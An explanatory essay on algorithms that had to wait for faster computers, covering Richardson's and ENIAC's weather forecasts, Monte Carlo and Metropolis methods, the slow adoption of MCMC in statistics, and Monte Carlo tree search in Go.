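# Algorithms that had to wait for faster computers

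## What does it mean for an algorithm to wait for hardware?

People can write down an algorithm, a fixed procedure for computing something, long before anyone has a machine that can run it fast enough to be useful. This has happened many times. Mathematicians knew how to estimate quantities from random trials, and researchers knew how to train layered neural networks, years before either practice became common. Slow machines explain part of the delay in such cases, and missing ideas and data explain another part. How much each factor contributed matters to anyone trying to predict when a method that looks hopeless today will become practical.

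Weather forecasting is an unusually well-documented case. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), by the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, describes how to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. His method divides the atmosphere into cells, lists the pressure and wind in each, and uses the equations of motion to work out the values a few hours later. Repeating this step extends the forecast. Richardson tested the method by hand on data from 20 May 1910, while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. He computed the changes over six hours at just two points in central Europe.

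Richardson wrote that this took him "the best part of six weeks". In *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, the meteorologist Peter Lynch (1993) estimated from Richardson's other figures that the work took about 960 hours, probably spread over two years at about ten hours a week. Richardson expected practised human "computers" to work ten times faster than he had, and calculated that 64,000 of them could just keep pace with the weather of the whole globe. Lynch recalculated the number as 204,800, and as more than a million for a forecast early enough to be useful.

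Richardson's forecast was also badly wrong. It had the surface pressure rising by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, on a day when the barometer hardly moved. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, rebuilt the calculation as a computer program and got the same result. When he corrected an imbalance between the pressures and winds in the starting data, the change shrank to about one hectopascal, so Richardson's method was sound and the error came from his starting data.

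In 1950, a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, led by the mathematician John von Neumann and the meteorologist Jule Charney, made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, a borrowed US Army machine with 18,000 valves. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recounts that five meteorologists worked on it for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, including the time for punching and sorting cards. Von Neumann estimated that one person would need five years to do the same computations by hand. Two years later, the institute's own computer made the same prediction in five minutes.

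In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch (2008) ran the 1950 algorithm on a Nokia 6300 mobile phone, which finished the main loop of a one-day forecast in less than a second. A laptop had taken about 30 milliseconds, making it roughly three million times faster than ENIAC. That ratio slightly overstates the laptop's speed advantage, since ENIAC's time includes the card handling.

Weather forecasting needed more than a faster computer. According to Lynch's history, meteorologists also lacked the theory to simplify the equations, mathematicians lacked stable numerical schemes, and nobody had regular measurements of the upper air until balloon-borne instruments came into use. A fast machine in 1922 would have given Richardson the same wrong answer sooner, though it would also have given him a chance to find out why it was wrong.

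### Units of measurement

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Lynch and Lynch estimate that the Nokia phone's peak was about 237 million FLOP/s, level with the Cray-1, the European weather centre's first supercomputer. The Cray drew 115 kilowatts, while the phone drew 1.5 watts.

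How long a computation takes depends on how many operations (FLOP) it needs and how many the hardware can perform per second (FLOP/s). Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the published experiments behind the Transformer, the neural-network design that today's language models are based on, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on hardware with a capacity of 85 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, that hardware would finish the work in five and a half days. A machine a hundred times slower could in principle do it in a year and a half.

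*Price-performance* is how many operations per second a given sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports it for GPUs in FLOP/s per dollar, adjusted for inflation. GPUs are chips that do many simple calculations at once, originally for graphics and now mostly for machine learning. Such figures generally use a chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

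*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to fit a model to data. The operations used to run the finished model are its *inference compute*. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 million times as many.

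Improvements in method can also be measured in compute. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) define a *compute-equivalent gain* in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model with the improvement is trained with an amount of compute C, and a model without it would need an estimated amount C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′ divided by C. For example, if the old method needs 500 units of compute to match what the new one does with 100, the gain is 5. A gain measured at one scale may not hold at another, and researchers have since tested this on Transformers.

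### Three ways to be held back

In the simplest case, existing computers cannot run the method at any useful size. The Princeton group met this problem before it used ENIAC. It first planned to solve the full equations of the atmosphere, which allow fast gravity waves. These waves hardly affect the weather, but they force the calculation to use short time steps, because a stability rule from 1928 makes the longest safe step shorter as the fastest wave gets faster. The forecast would have needed so many steps that the available computers could not have handled it. Charney derived simplified equations in which gravity waves do not occur, so the forecast needed less computing power and ENIAC could step through a day one hour at a time.

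A method may also run and still be less accurate than a simpler one. In weather forecasting, the simplest alternative is persistence, the guess that tomorrow's map will look like today's. Whether the computed forecasts of 1950 were better than persistence depends on the measure. Charney's group judged its four forecasts by eye. When Lynch reconstructed and scored them, persistence had a lower root-mean-square error in three of the four cases, though in two of those the scores were about equal. On a different score, based on how well a forecast gets the important gradients right, the computed forecasts were clearly better in three cases.

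When an algorithm loses to a rival, slow hardware isn't necessarily the reason. Some years later, weather services tried models with several layers of atmosphere, found that they did poorly, and went back to single-layer models. The meteorologist Norman Phillips traced large errors in a two-layer model to the way its equations approximated the wind, and a different formulation gave markedly better forecasts without needing a faster computer.

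The remaining case is a method that runs, but too slowly for anyone to develop it by trial and error. Richardson suspected that his starting winds caused the error in his forecast, and discussed several ways of smoothing them. But another run would have taken about 96 hours of arithmetic, even at the tenfold speed he expected from practice, and he published the forecast with the error in it. On Lynch's laptop, running the ENIAC model from a hundred different starting maps would take three seconds.

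Machine learning has the same dependence on experiments. Barnett points out that researchers need compute to develop and test a new method, in addition to the compute needed to use it. Developing some methods takes few operations in total but a lot of hardware at once. The work on ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of one model over many GPUs, used a negligible number of FLOP but ran on hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. Delays caused by a lack of hardware for experiments are the hardest to find in the historical record, because they leave no finished algorithm behind and an idea that nobody could test may never have been published.

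### The crossover point

Whether a new method is faster than a simpler one often depends on the size of the problem. Suppose the simple method takes n² steps to process n items, and the new one takes 1,000 × n × log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of times you must halve n to reach 1. The factor of 1,000 represents overhead, the extra work the new method does on each item.

With 1,000 items, the simple method needs a million steps and the new one about ten million. With a million items, the simple method needs a trillion steps and the new one about 20 billion, fifty times fewer. The two methods need the same number of steps when n = 1,000 × log₂ n, at about 13,700 items. This is the *crossover point*, the problem size or compute budget above which the new method beats the one it replaces. By analogy with the measure for AI models, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 0.1 at a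 thousand items, 1 at the crossover and 50 at a million.

Hardware comes in through the budget. Give each method one hour on a machine that does 1,000 steps a second. The simple method gets through about 1,900 items and the new one about 410, and a sensible programmer picks the simple one. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the simple method handles 1.9 million items in the hour and the new one some 130 million. Neither algorithm has changed. The preference flips at roughly 52,000 steps a second, where an hour buys the 190 million steps that either method needs for 13,700 items. (All this presumes that somebody has 13,700 items to process. A faster machine is no help to a method that is short of data.)

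Some algorithms overtake their simpler rivals only on inputs too large for any machine ever to handle. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether some three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes on the order of n² steps, and decades of research had sped it up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, using an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. This is a major theoretical result because it refutes a hypothesis from which computer scientists had inferred that many other problems are hard.

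The new 3SUM algorithm is useless for saving time on a computer. Suppose there is no overhead and the old and new methods take exactly n^2 and n^1.9992 steps. The new one is then faster by a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 2 per cent for a trillion numbers. To halve the work, n must be 2^1,250, a number with 377 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A randomised version for real numbers, in the same paper, has an exponent of 1.998 but still needs a list of 2^500 numbers to halve the work. Fast 3SUM will become useful only if somebody lowers the exponent much further, which better chips cannot do.

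### From a shortfall to a number of years

If faster computers can eventually reach the crossover, we can convert the shortfall in compute into a waiting time. When the compute that people can afford grows by a factor of g every year, an algorithm that needs G times as much as they can afford now has to wait log G ÷ log g years, but it is hard to choose the right value for g.

The wait can be estimated from growth in price-performance, which suits a user with a fixed budget. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) gives the usual figure of 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap takes about 26 years to close. Another option is growth in the training compute of notable AI models, roughly those that set a record, were highly cited, mattered historically or were widely used. Epoch AI found that this compute grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024,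 which would close the same gap in about five years. Both waits are shorter under the newer figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, Rahman's estimate | 1.3 times | 26 |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI | 1.49 times | 17 |
| Training compute of notable models, 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI | 4.1 times | 5 |
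| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI | 5 times | 4 |

The newer price-performance figure is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 per cent a year, which implies a wait of 14 to 22 years. Growth was also uneven, with almost none until the middle of 2024, then about a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Single machines can improve even more abruptly. The Princeton group's run time fell from 24 hours to five minutes in two years, a 288-fold speedup that a smooth growth curve would not have predicted.

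What separates the slow rows of the table from the fast ones is mostly money. Developers bought more chips and ran them for longer, and training costs rose about 3.5 times a year. Over the four and a bit years that the fastest row needs, costs growing at that rate multiply by about 200. The leading AI companies did not wait for the price to fall, or not for long; they paid it. A university group with a flat budget faces the 17 or 26 years. (The order can also be reversed, with enough hardware for powerful AI already in place before anyone has the software, which is one meaning of *hardware overhang*.)

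Whether an algorithm is impractical depends on the size of the problem, the budget and the date. It was physically possible for a government in 1922 to hire Richardson's 64,000 clerks, but no weather service would have paid them, especially for a method whose only trial had gone so badly. Charney likewise called the slowness of his own day-long runs on ENIAC "purely a technological problem", a view he could reasonably take with the institute's new machine two years away.

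## Why did Monte Carlo methods spread only with electronic computers?

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by averaging the results of many random trials. For example, the area under the curve x² between 0 and 1 is exactly one third, by calculus. A Monte Carlo method can estimate this area by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and averaging their squares. Draws of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give squares of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.37. With more draws, the average approaches one third.

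How fast the average settles depends on how much single results vary. The variance of one squared draw (its average squared distance from the mean, one third) is 1/5 − 1/9, or about 0.089. Variances of independent trials add, so the sum of N results has a variance of 0.089 × N. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², giving 0.089 ÷ N. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.3 ÷ √N. A hundred trials give an error of around 0.03, and ten thousand give 0.003. The same argument works for any quantity whose trials have a finite variance, with a different number in place of 0.3, so each additional correct digit takes 100 times as many trials.

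Random sampling is a poor way to integrate x² from 0 to 1. Dividing the interval into ten equal strips and averaging the squares of their midpoints gives an error of only 0.0008, while random sampling needs 128,000 trials to do as well. But a grid with ten points per variable needs 100 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for twenty, whereas the error of random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, however many variables there are. Random sampling therefore becomes the better method once a problem has enough variables, but most problems of that size are too big to do by hand.

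### A hundred trials by hand

If a clerk needs one minute per trial, a hundred trials take under two hours, ten thousand take a month of working days, and a million take eight years. People who knew the principle therefore had little use for it. The Comte de Buffon showed in 1777 how to estimate π by dropping a needle on a ruled grid, and publishers later sold books of random digits for hand calculation. Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos who gave the method its present name, writes in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987) that statistical sampling had fallen out of use by the 1940s because the calculations were so long and tedious.

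In Rome in the early 1930s, the physicist Enrico Fermi used the Monte Carlo method to study neutrons, sampling their paths with a small adding machine on nights when he couldn't sleep. The accuracy of his predictions astonished his colleagues. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) links the lack of recognition for this work to the lack of computers. Fermi also never published it, which would have been enough to keep it obscure even if computers had been available.

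Monte Carlo methods revived after 1946, when the Los Alamos mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recovering from an illness, tried to calculate the chance of winning at Canfield solitaire. Eckhardt (1987) quotes his recollection that, after spending a lot of time on the combinatorics, he wondered whether to deal a hundred games and count the wins. Go programs would later judge positions in a similar way, by random play-outs. A hundred games of solitaire would have estimated the chance of winning with a typical error of at most five percentage points. Ulam had also just seen what ENIAC, an electronic computer, could do, and he immediately thought of applying the method to neutrons.

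### Neutrons on ENIAC

Los Alamos needed to know how fast neutrons multiply in a bomb. Physicists knew fairly well what a single neutron might do next: escape, bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed, or split a nucleus and release more neutrons. Haigh, Priestley and Rope explain in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* that these events could occur in so many sequences that nobody could reduce them to a solvable equation. A Monte Carlo calculation follows individual neutrons instead. One random number sets how far the neutron flies before it hits something, another picks the kind of collision, and others set the new speed and direction. If the nucleus splits, the calculation follows each new neutron in the same way.

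In March 1947, John von Neumann sent Los Alamos a letter that broke the simulation of a neutron collision into 81 simple steps. He estimated that ENIAC could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. A clerk taking ten seconds per step would need about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

ENIAC was over a thousand times faster than its closest electromechanical competitor, according to Actinide Research Quarterly (2023). Because Monte Carlo error falls with the square root of the number of samples, a thousandfold increase in speed reduces the error by a factor of only about 32, or one and a half extra digits of accuracy. That was still a large gain for bomb designers who had no usable answer before.

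The Army was moving ENIAC to Maryland at the time, so Fermi designed a substitute. The FERMIAC was a 30-centimetre brass trolley that an operator rolled across a scale drawing of a nuclear device, using random digits to choose each direction and distance. Sood, Forster and colleagues (2021), in *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos*, report that a group at the laboratory used it from 1947 to 1949, with at least 100 starting neutrons per problem. Such a sample can show whether the neutron population is growing or shrinking. Hand-operated Monte Carlo was therefore possible, and even useful when people urgently needed an answer and a rough one was enough.

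Klara von Neumann, who had no scientific training beyond school, did much of the programming for ENIAC and ran the first calculations with Metropolis in April and May 1948. Over ten 16-hour days, with about half of that time productive, the machine completed 160 cycles of 100 neutrons each on seven problems, at about half an hour per cycle. A second series in the autumn produced about 100,000 punched cards in three weeks, although one problem contained an error and had to be rerun.

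On ENIAC, the main bottleneck was reading and punching cards, not arithmetic. Handling cards took thousands of times longer than electronic operations, and Haigh and colleagues show how the programmers reduced their use of cards. Von Neumann first planned to put the random numbers on cards, but the finished program generated them by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits. It also followed a neutron through several collisions before punching a card. This more flexible program required converting ENIAC to a new way of storing instructions, which took the team months and delayed the first run.

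Even so, the order of events makes hardware the best explanation for this first wait. Sampling was already an old idea when ENIAC did its first real work in December 1945. Ulam proposed reviving the method within a year, and by the middle of 1949 it had its own symposium in Los Angeles. Metropolis thought engineers could have built ENIAC before the United States entered the war in December 1941, since they made it from components the military had rejected. If he was right, a lack of funding delayed ENIAC.

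### The Metropolis algorithm

Plain random sampling fails on some problems, on any machine. One example is calculating the pressure of a material made of disks that cannot overlap. An arrangement of 224 disks on a flat surface has 448 coordinates, far too many to integrate over with a grid. Placing the disks at random doesn't work either, because in a crowded box some of them almost always overlap and the trial is wasted.

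Los Alamos had a new computer in 1952, the MANIAC, but it was too small and slow to follow the disks as they moved and collided. *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm* (Gubernatis, 2005) reports Rosenbluth's recollection, half a century later, that the physicist Edward Teller suggested averaging over possible arrangements of the disks instead of over time. Rosenbluth also recalled that he and Arianna Rosenbluth then did all the work, and that Metropolis contributed only computer time. A shortage of computing power thus helped bring about one of the most widely used algorithms in science.

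The algorithm visits states in proportion to chosen weights. For example, if three boxes, A, B and C, have weights 1, 2 and 3, it should spend one sixth of the time in A, one third in B and half in C.

1. Start in any box.
2. Propose one of the other two boxes, each with equal probability.
3. If the proposed box has a larger weight, move there.
4. If it has a smaller weight, divide that weight by the weight of the current box, and move with that probability. From C to A the probability is one third.
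5. Record the current box, whether or not you moved, and return to step 2.

If 600 people all start in A and follow these rules independently, the expected numbers in each box, rounded to whole people, soon approach the target.

| Moves made | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 125 | 175 | 300 |
| 3 | 94 | 206 | 300 |
| 4 | 102 | 198 | 300 |
| Target | 100 | 200 | 300 |

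Once boxes A, B and C hold 100, 200 and 300 people, the expected numbers stop changing. Of the 100 in A, 50 propose moving to B and all of them move. Of the 200 in B, 100 propose moving to A and half of them move, which sends 50 back. The other pairs of boxes balance in the same way, and this balance is the core of the proof that the method works. Recording failed moves is also essential, because anyone who wrote down a box only after a successful move would find C in 37.5 per cent of the records instead of 50 per cent.

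The rules use only ratios of weights, so nobody has to know their total. The total is 6 for three boxes, but for 224 disks it is an integral over 448 variables. In the physical version, the weight of an arrangement is exp(−E/kT), where E is its energy, T the temperature and k a constant. Arrangements with overlapping disks have infinite energy and therefore zero weight, and all others have equal weights. The computer shifts one disk a short random distance, keeps the move if nothing overlaps, and otherwise puts the disk back and counts the old arrangement again.

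In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) report that one cycle, which moved each of the 224 disks once, took about three minutes. They discarded the first cycles, up to 16 of them, so that the disks could lose their regular starting pattern, and averaged over the next 48 to 64. Each pressure took four to five hours to calculate and had an error of about 3 per cent. Because the error falls with the square root of the running time, reducing it to 0.3 per cent would have taken around three weeks of continuous running for each pressure.

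That accuracy did not settle how the disks change from fluid to solid. In *Hard-disk computer simulations*, Li, Nishikawa and colleagues (2022) describe a controversy over this question that lasted several decades, and argue that researchers had underestimated how hard it is to calculate the pressure. They computed definite pressures for up to a million disks, using both the Metropolis algorithm on massively parallel hardware and a newer sampling method. Much of the progress in this field came from better algorithms. Gubernatis writes that, on some problems, modern ones are up to a million times more efficient than the original.

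### Thirty-seven more years

Physicists had the Metropolis algorithm from 1953, but mainstream statisticians took it up only around 1990, even though many of them badly needed it. In Bayesian statistics, you start with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, multiply it by the probability of the data given each possible set of values, and divide by a total so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. The total is an integral over all the unknowns, and with more than a few of them it was usually impossible to calculate. The Metropolis algorithm doesn't need this total. It belongs to a family of methods that statisticians call Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, because the trials form a chain in which each state depends only on the one before.

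In 1970 the statistician W. K. Hastings extended the algorithm to lopsided proposals. If the procedure proposes y from x with probability q(y|x), and the weights are π(x) and π(y), it should accept the move with probability

min(1, [π(y) × q(x|y)] ÷ [π(x) × q(y|x)]).

In the three-box example, the two q terms are equal and cancel. Hastings published the method in a leading statistics journal as a tool for statisticians, but most of them ignored it. Robert and Casella write that after some follow-up work by his student Peskun, MCMC lay dormant in statistics for about ten years.

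Stuart and Donald Geman revived Gibbs sampling in 1984 with a paper on image processing that gave the method its name. A Gibbs sampler redraws one unknown at a time from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. Suppose we want to estimate the true average score of every school in a district from a few pupils each. In one school, four pupils average 70. The sampler's current values are an average of 60 across schools, a variance of 25 between schools and a variance of 100 between pupils in the same school. The average of four pupils then has a variance of 100/4, which is also 25, so the sampler gives 60 and 70 equal weight. It draws the school's true average from a bell curve centred on 65, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. It does the same for the other schools, redraws the district average and the two variances, and starts again. Each step is easy to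 compute, although calculating the distribution of all the unknowns together is hard.

Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith used a model of this form as an example in their 1990 paper, which persuaded mainstream statisticians. Robert and Casella heard Smith present the general method at a workshop in Québec in June 1989, and they remember the audience's shock. By February 1991 there was enough work for a three-day conference, with talks on HIV progression, gene mapping and archaeology.

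### Slow machines or missing knowledge?

Robert and Casella attribute the gap partly to a lack of computing power, since earlier machines could not have handled most of the problems people now solve with MCMC. They also say all the pieces were in place by the mid-1980s. Both were participants and rely mostly on memories and a close reading of the papers, so the claim is worth checking against what is known about the machines.

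A small model was probably feasible much earlier. A model of ten schools has 13 unknowns, one for each school plus the district average and two variances. A thousand rounds of Gibbs sampling take 13,000 draws, and in 1953 MANIAC attempted between 11,000 and 14,000 moves to calculate a single pressure. The comparison is rough because the arithmetic per update differs, but it suggests that a statistician could have fitted such a model if they had known the method and been given a few hours on MANIAC. Large models, and the trial and error of developing a method, would have needed more computer time. Slow and scarce machines are therefore still a plausible part of the reason most statisticians did not use these methods in the 1960s and 1970s.

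Electronic computers explain much less about how these methods spread in the 1980s. By then, researchers in image analysis and spatial statistics were using Gibbs and Metropolis algorithms, and a 1987 textbook on simulation described the Metropolis method, but most other statisticians with similar computers did not use it. That same year, Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong published what Robert and Casella consider essentially the same ingredients as Gelfand and Smith's paper. Their paper had far less effect, although it appeared in a prominent journal with published discussion. Its name for the method, "data augmentation", made it sound like a technique for missing data, and its mathematics was difficult. Tanner and Wong also proposed many simulated draws at every iteration, and one discussant worried about how much computation this would take. One draw per iteration would have been enough,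 but they mentioned that only at the end, as an extreme case.

Statisticians were probably slow to adopt the method more because they didn't know about it or trust it than because the theory was missing. The 1953 paper already contained a proof, and Hastings had given a general one for updating one component at a time. The statistician Julian Besag came close to Gibbs sampling in 1974, but wrote a year later that the technique was unlikely to help much outside problems with binary variables. Much of the careful theory came after statisticians had adopted the method. Luke Tierney published his influential account of when these chains converge in 1994, and in 1996 James Hobert and Casella warned that some of the Gibbs samplers people were running could not converge.

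Software was another obstacle. Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter (1994), in *A language and program for complex Bayesian modelling*, complained that every application so far had required its own program in a language such as C or Fortran. Their package BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling) let users describe a model and left the sampling to the computer. The project began in 1989, before Gelfand and Smith's paper was published, and drew on the Gemans' work and on artificial intelligence research. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *The BUGS project*, credit the package with raising awareness of Bayesian modelling. As its developers they are not neutral, but Robert and Casella also count its early arrival among the reasons for the method's success.

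Hardware can explain a good part of the first 30 of the 37 years, at least for large models, but very little of the last five.

### Sampling on today's hardware

MCMC is now routine, but the older versions struggle with large models. Holbrook, Nishimura and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Statistics and Data Science in the Twenty-first Century*, explain that as the number of unknowns grows, a Metropolis sampler must propose smaller moves and so needs many more of them, while each move often takes longer to compute. A common remedy is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current state as a moving object with momentum, uses the slope of the probability surface to steer it towards likely regions, and then accepts or rejects where it ends up. This works for tens of thousands of unknowns. Its literature is large enough that *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) surveys only its use for hierarchical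 models, such as the one in the school example.

Users rarely write their own samplers. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026), for example, uses a ready-made package to run the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that automatically sets the length of each move. Running several chains in parallel on a GPU made the sampling three to five times faster.

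That is a modest gain for a chip designed to do thousands of things at once, and some samplers gain nothing. In tests reported in *MC²A* (2025), an Nvidia GPU was slower than an ordinary Intel processor. This is partly because the steps of a chain must happen in order. More processors can run more chains, but each chain still has to move away from its starting point one step at a time, as the disks did on MANIAC.

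## Why did Go programs turn to random play-outs only in 2006?

Ulam's idea for solitaire, to deal a hundred games and count the wins, also works for judging a position in a board game. The program finishes the game from that position many times with random moves and uses the share of wins as its estimate. Each of these games is called a *play-out*. The physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that worked this way in 1993, but the leading programs adopted the method only after 2006. In 2016, a program developed from them beat one of the best players in the world.

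In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19 but sometimes 9 by 9. You capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank is worth roughly one extra stone at the start.

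### Why the chess method failed

A conventional chess program tries every move, every reply and so on to a certain depth, then scores the positions it reaches, largely by counting pieces. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts the number of possible moves per turn at 37 in chess and about 200 in Go. Looking six moves ahead therefore means examining 2.6 billion sequences in chess and 64 trillion in Go. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the chess search would take 13 seconds and the Go search nearly four days. Real programs skip branches that cannot change the result, which makes both searches much shorter, but the Go search still takes far longer.

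The number of moves cannot be the whole explanation. Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet programs built like chess programs could not beat experienced humans at it. These programs lacked a fast way to score a position. Counting stones is a poor measure in Go, where a player can be behind in territory and still have the better prospects. A chess program can also stop its search at a quiet position, one with no captures pending, but most Go positions are not quiet in that sense.

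### Brügmann's program

Play-outs avoid the scoring problem because anyone can count a finished game. Brügmann (1993), in *Monte Carlo Go*, took the idea from physics, where researchers had used the Metropolis algorithm for decades. His program, Gobble, contained almost nothing but the rules of Go and a ban on filling in the enclosed points that keep a group alive. On the 9×9 board it played at about 25 kyu, which is weak but better than the 30 to 35 kyu usual for a human who has played a few games. Gobble needed a head start of two or three stones against a 16-kyu version of Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time.

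Brügmann developed his Go program on a PC with a 286 processor, already a slow machine in 1993. The PC took about a minute to run several hundred play-outs, and an IBM workstation took a few seconds. He estimated that he would need around 10,000 play-outs to value a move to within one point, because the scores of random games vary by about 100 points and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. An empty 9×9 board has 81 possible moves, so valuing them all would take 810,000 play-outs, or 27 hours at 500 a minute.

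He got round this with a shortcut. If Black was the first to occupy a point, whether at move 5 or move 50, Gobble credited that point with the result of the whole game, so each play-out provided evidence about dozens of moves. Chaslot (2006) attributes the shortcut to a lack of computing power. The shortcut worked surprisingly well. After 10,000 play-outs from the empty board, Gobble valued the centre at about five points and the corners at one or two, which matches the usual advice to beginners on a small board.

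The shortcut ignores the order of moves, but some moves are good only as the answer to another. Brügmann saw that he could fix this by recording how well each move did after particular earlier moves. He noted that, taken far enough, this amounts to a complete search of the game. But filling the extra records would take many more play-outs, so he postponed the idea. Other Go programmers mostly ignored his work. In *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom (2009) lists his program as the first Monte Carlo program, describes it as "not taken seriously", and dates the revival to a group in Paris around 2000.

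### Growing a tree

Plain play-outs can overrate a bad move, no matter how many are run. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 50 replies, of which 49 lose and one wins. A random opponent finds the winning reply in only one game out of 50, so the move looks excellent. Playing more games makes this misleading estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

Monte Carlo tree search fixes this by also recording results for the replies. It stores positions in a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move, and repeats four steps until time runs out.

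1. Selection: starting at the root, follow moves through the stored tree, preferring those that have done well or have had few trials.
2. Expansion: where the path leaves the tree, add one new position.
3. Play-out: finish the game from there with random moves.
4. Back-up: add the result to the record of every stored position along the path.

In the example, the winning reply soon has the best record of the 50. The selection step then picks it in most games, so the estimate for the move that allowed it falls sharply.

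Two papers from 2006 set out the method, with different rules for selection and back-up. Coulom, a French computer scientist, worked out his back-up rule by experiment. Averaging all the play-outs from a position gives a value that is too low for the player to move, because the average includes the bad moves tried along the way. Using the value of the best move so far gives a result that is too high, because with few trials the best-looking move is usually the luckiest. On a sample of 1,500 positions, the typical error after 128 play-outs was 6 points for the average and 42 for the best move's value. After 262,144 play-outs, the best move's value was slightly more accurate than the average. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used a formula that shifts from the average to the best move's value as play-outs accumulate.

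Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took their selection rule from a problem about gambling. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and the ones that might turn out better. One good answer is to score every option optimistically and take the highest score. For a move in Go, a common form of the score is

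W ÷ N + C × √(ln n ÷ N),

where N is the number of play-outs that began with this move, W is how many of them the player to move won, n is the number of play-outs from the position in total, ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that sets how much to explore. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. Here are three moves after 30 play-outs, with C set to 1.

| Move | Wins | Play-outs | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
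|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The rule picks C, which has lost both its games, because two games are weak evidence. If C loses again, its score drops to 1.07 and B is next. No move is permanently dropped, because the logarithm keeps growing, but bad moves are tried less and less often. Earlier programs had saved time by permanently discarding moves that looked weak, but they sometimes discarded the best one.

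Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with this rule the chance of choosing the wrong move falls to zero as the number of play-outs increases. They tested it on artificial game trees and on steering a sailing boat through changing winds, but not on Go. In the artificial games, plain play-outs levelled off at a substantial error rate, while play-outs guided by the rule kept improving. Wang and Gelly then built MoGo, the first Go program to use the rule, and described it in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*.

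### What extra play-outs bought

Both programs played better with more time. Crazy Stone won 25 per cent of its 9×9 games against GNU Go, a conventional program, when it had four minutes for the whole game, 32 per cent with eight minutes and 36 per cent with sixteen. MoGo, with purely random play-outs, won 26 per cent with five seconds per move, 42 per cent with twenty and 52 per cent with sixty. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning, giving MoGo twelve times as long raised its strength by about 190 points, or 54 for each doubling.

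Other programs gained more from extra compute. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected tests in which doubling the compute added something like 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared 104 results by Go programs since 1990 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more Elo points, or 74 per doubling. Differences in compute accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in strength, compared with 88 per cent in chess. These are correlations, and later programs also had better algorithms, so some of that 49 per cent may be due to the algorithms.

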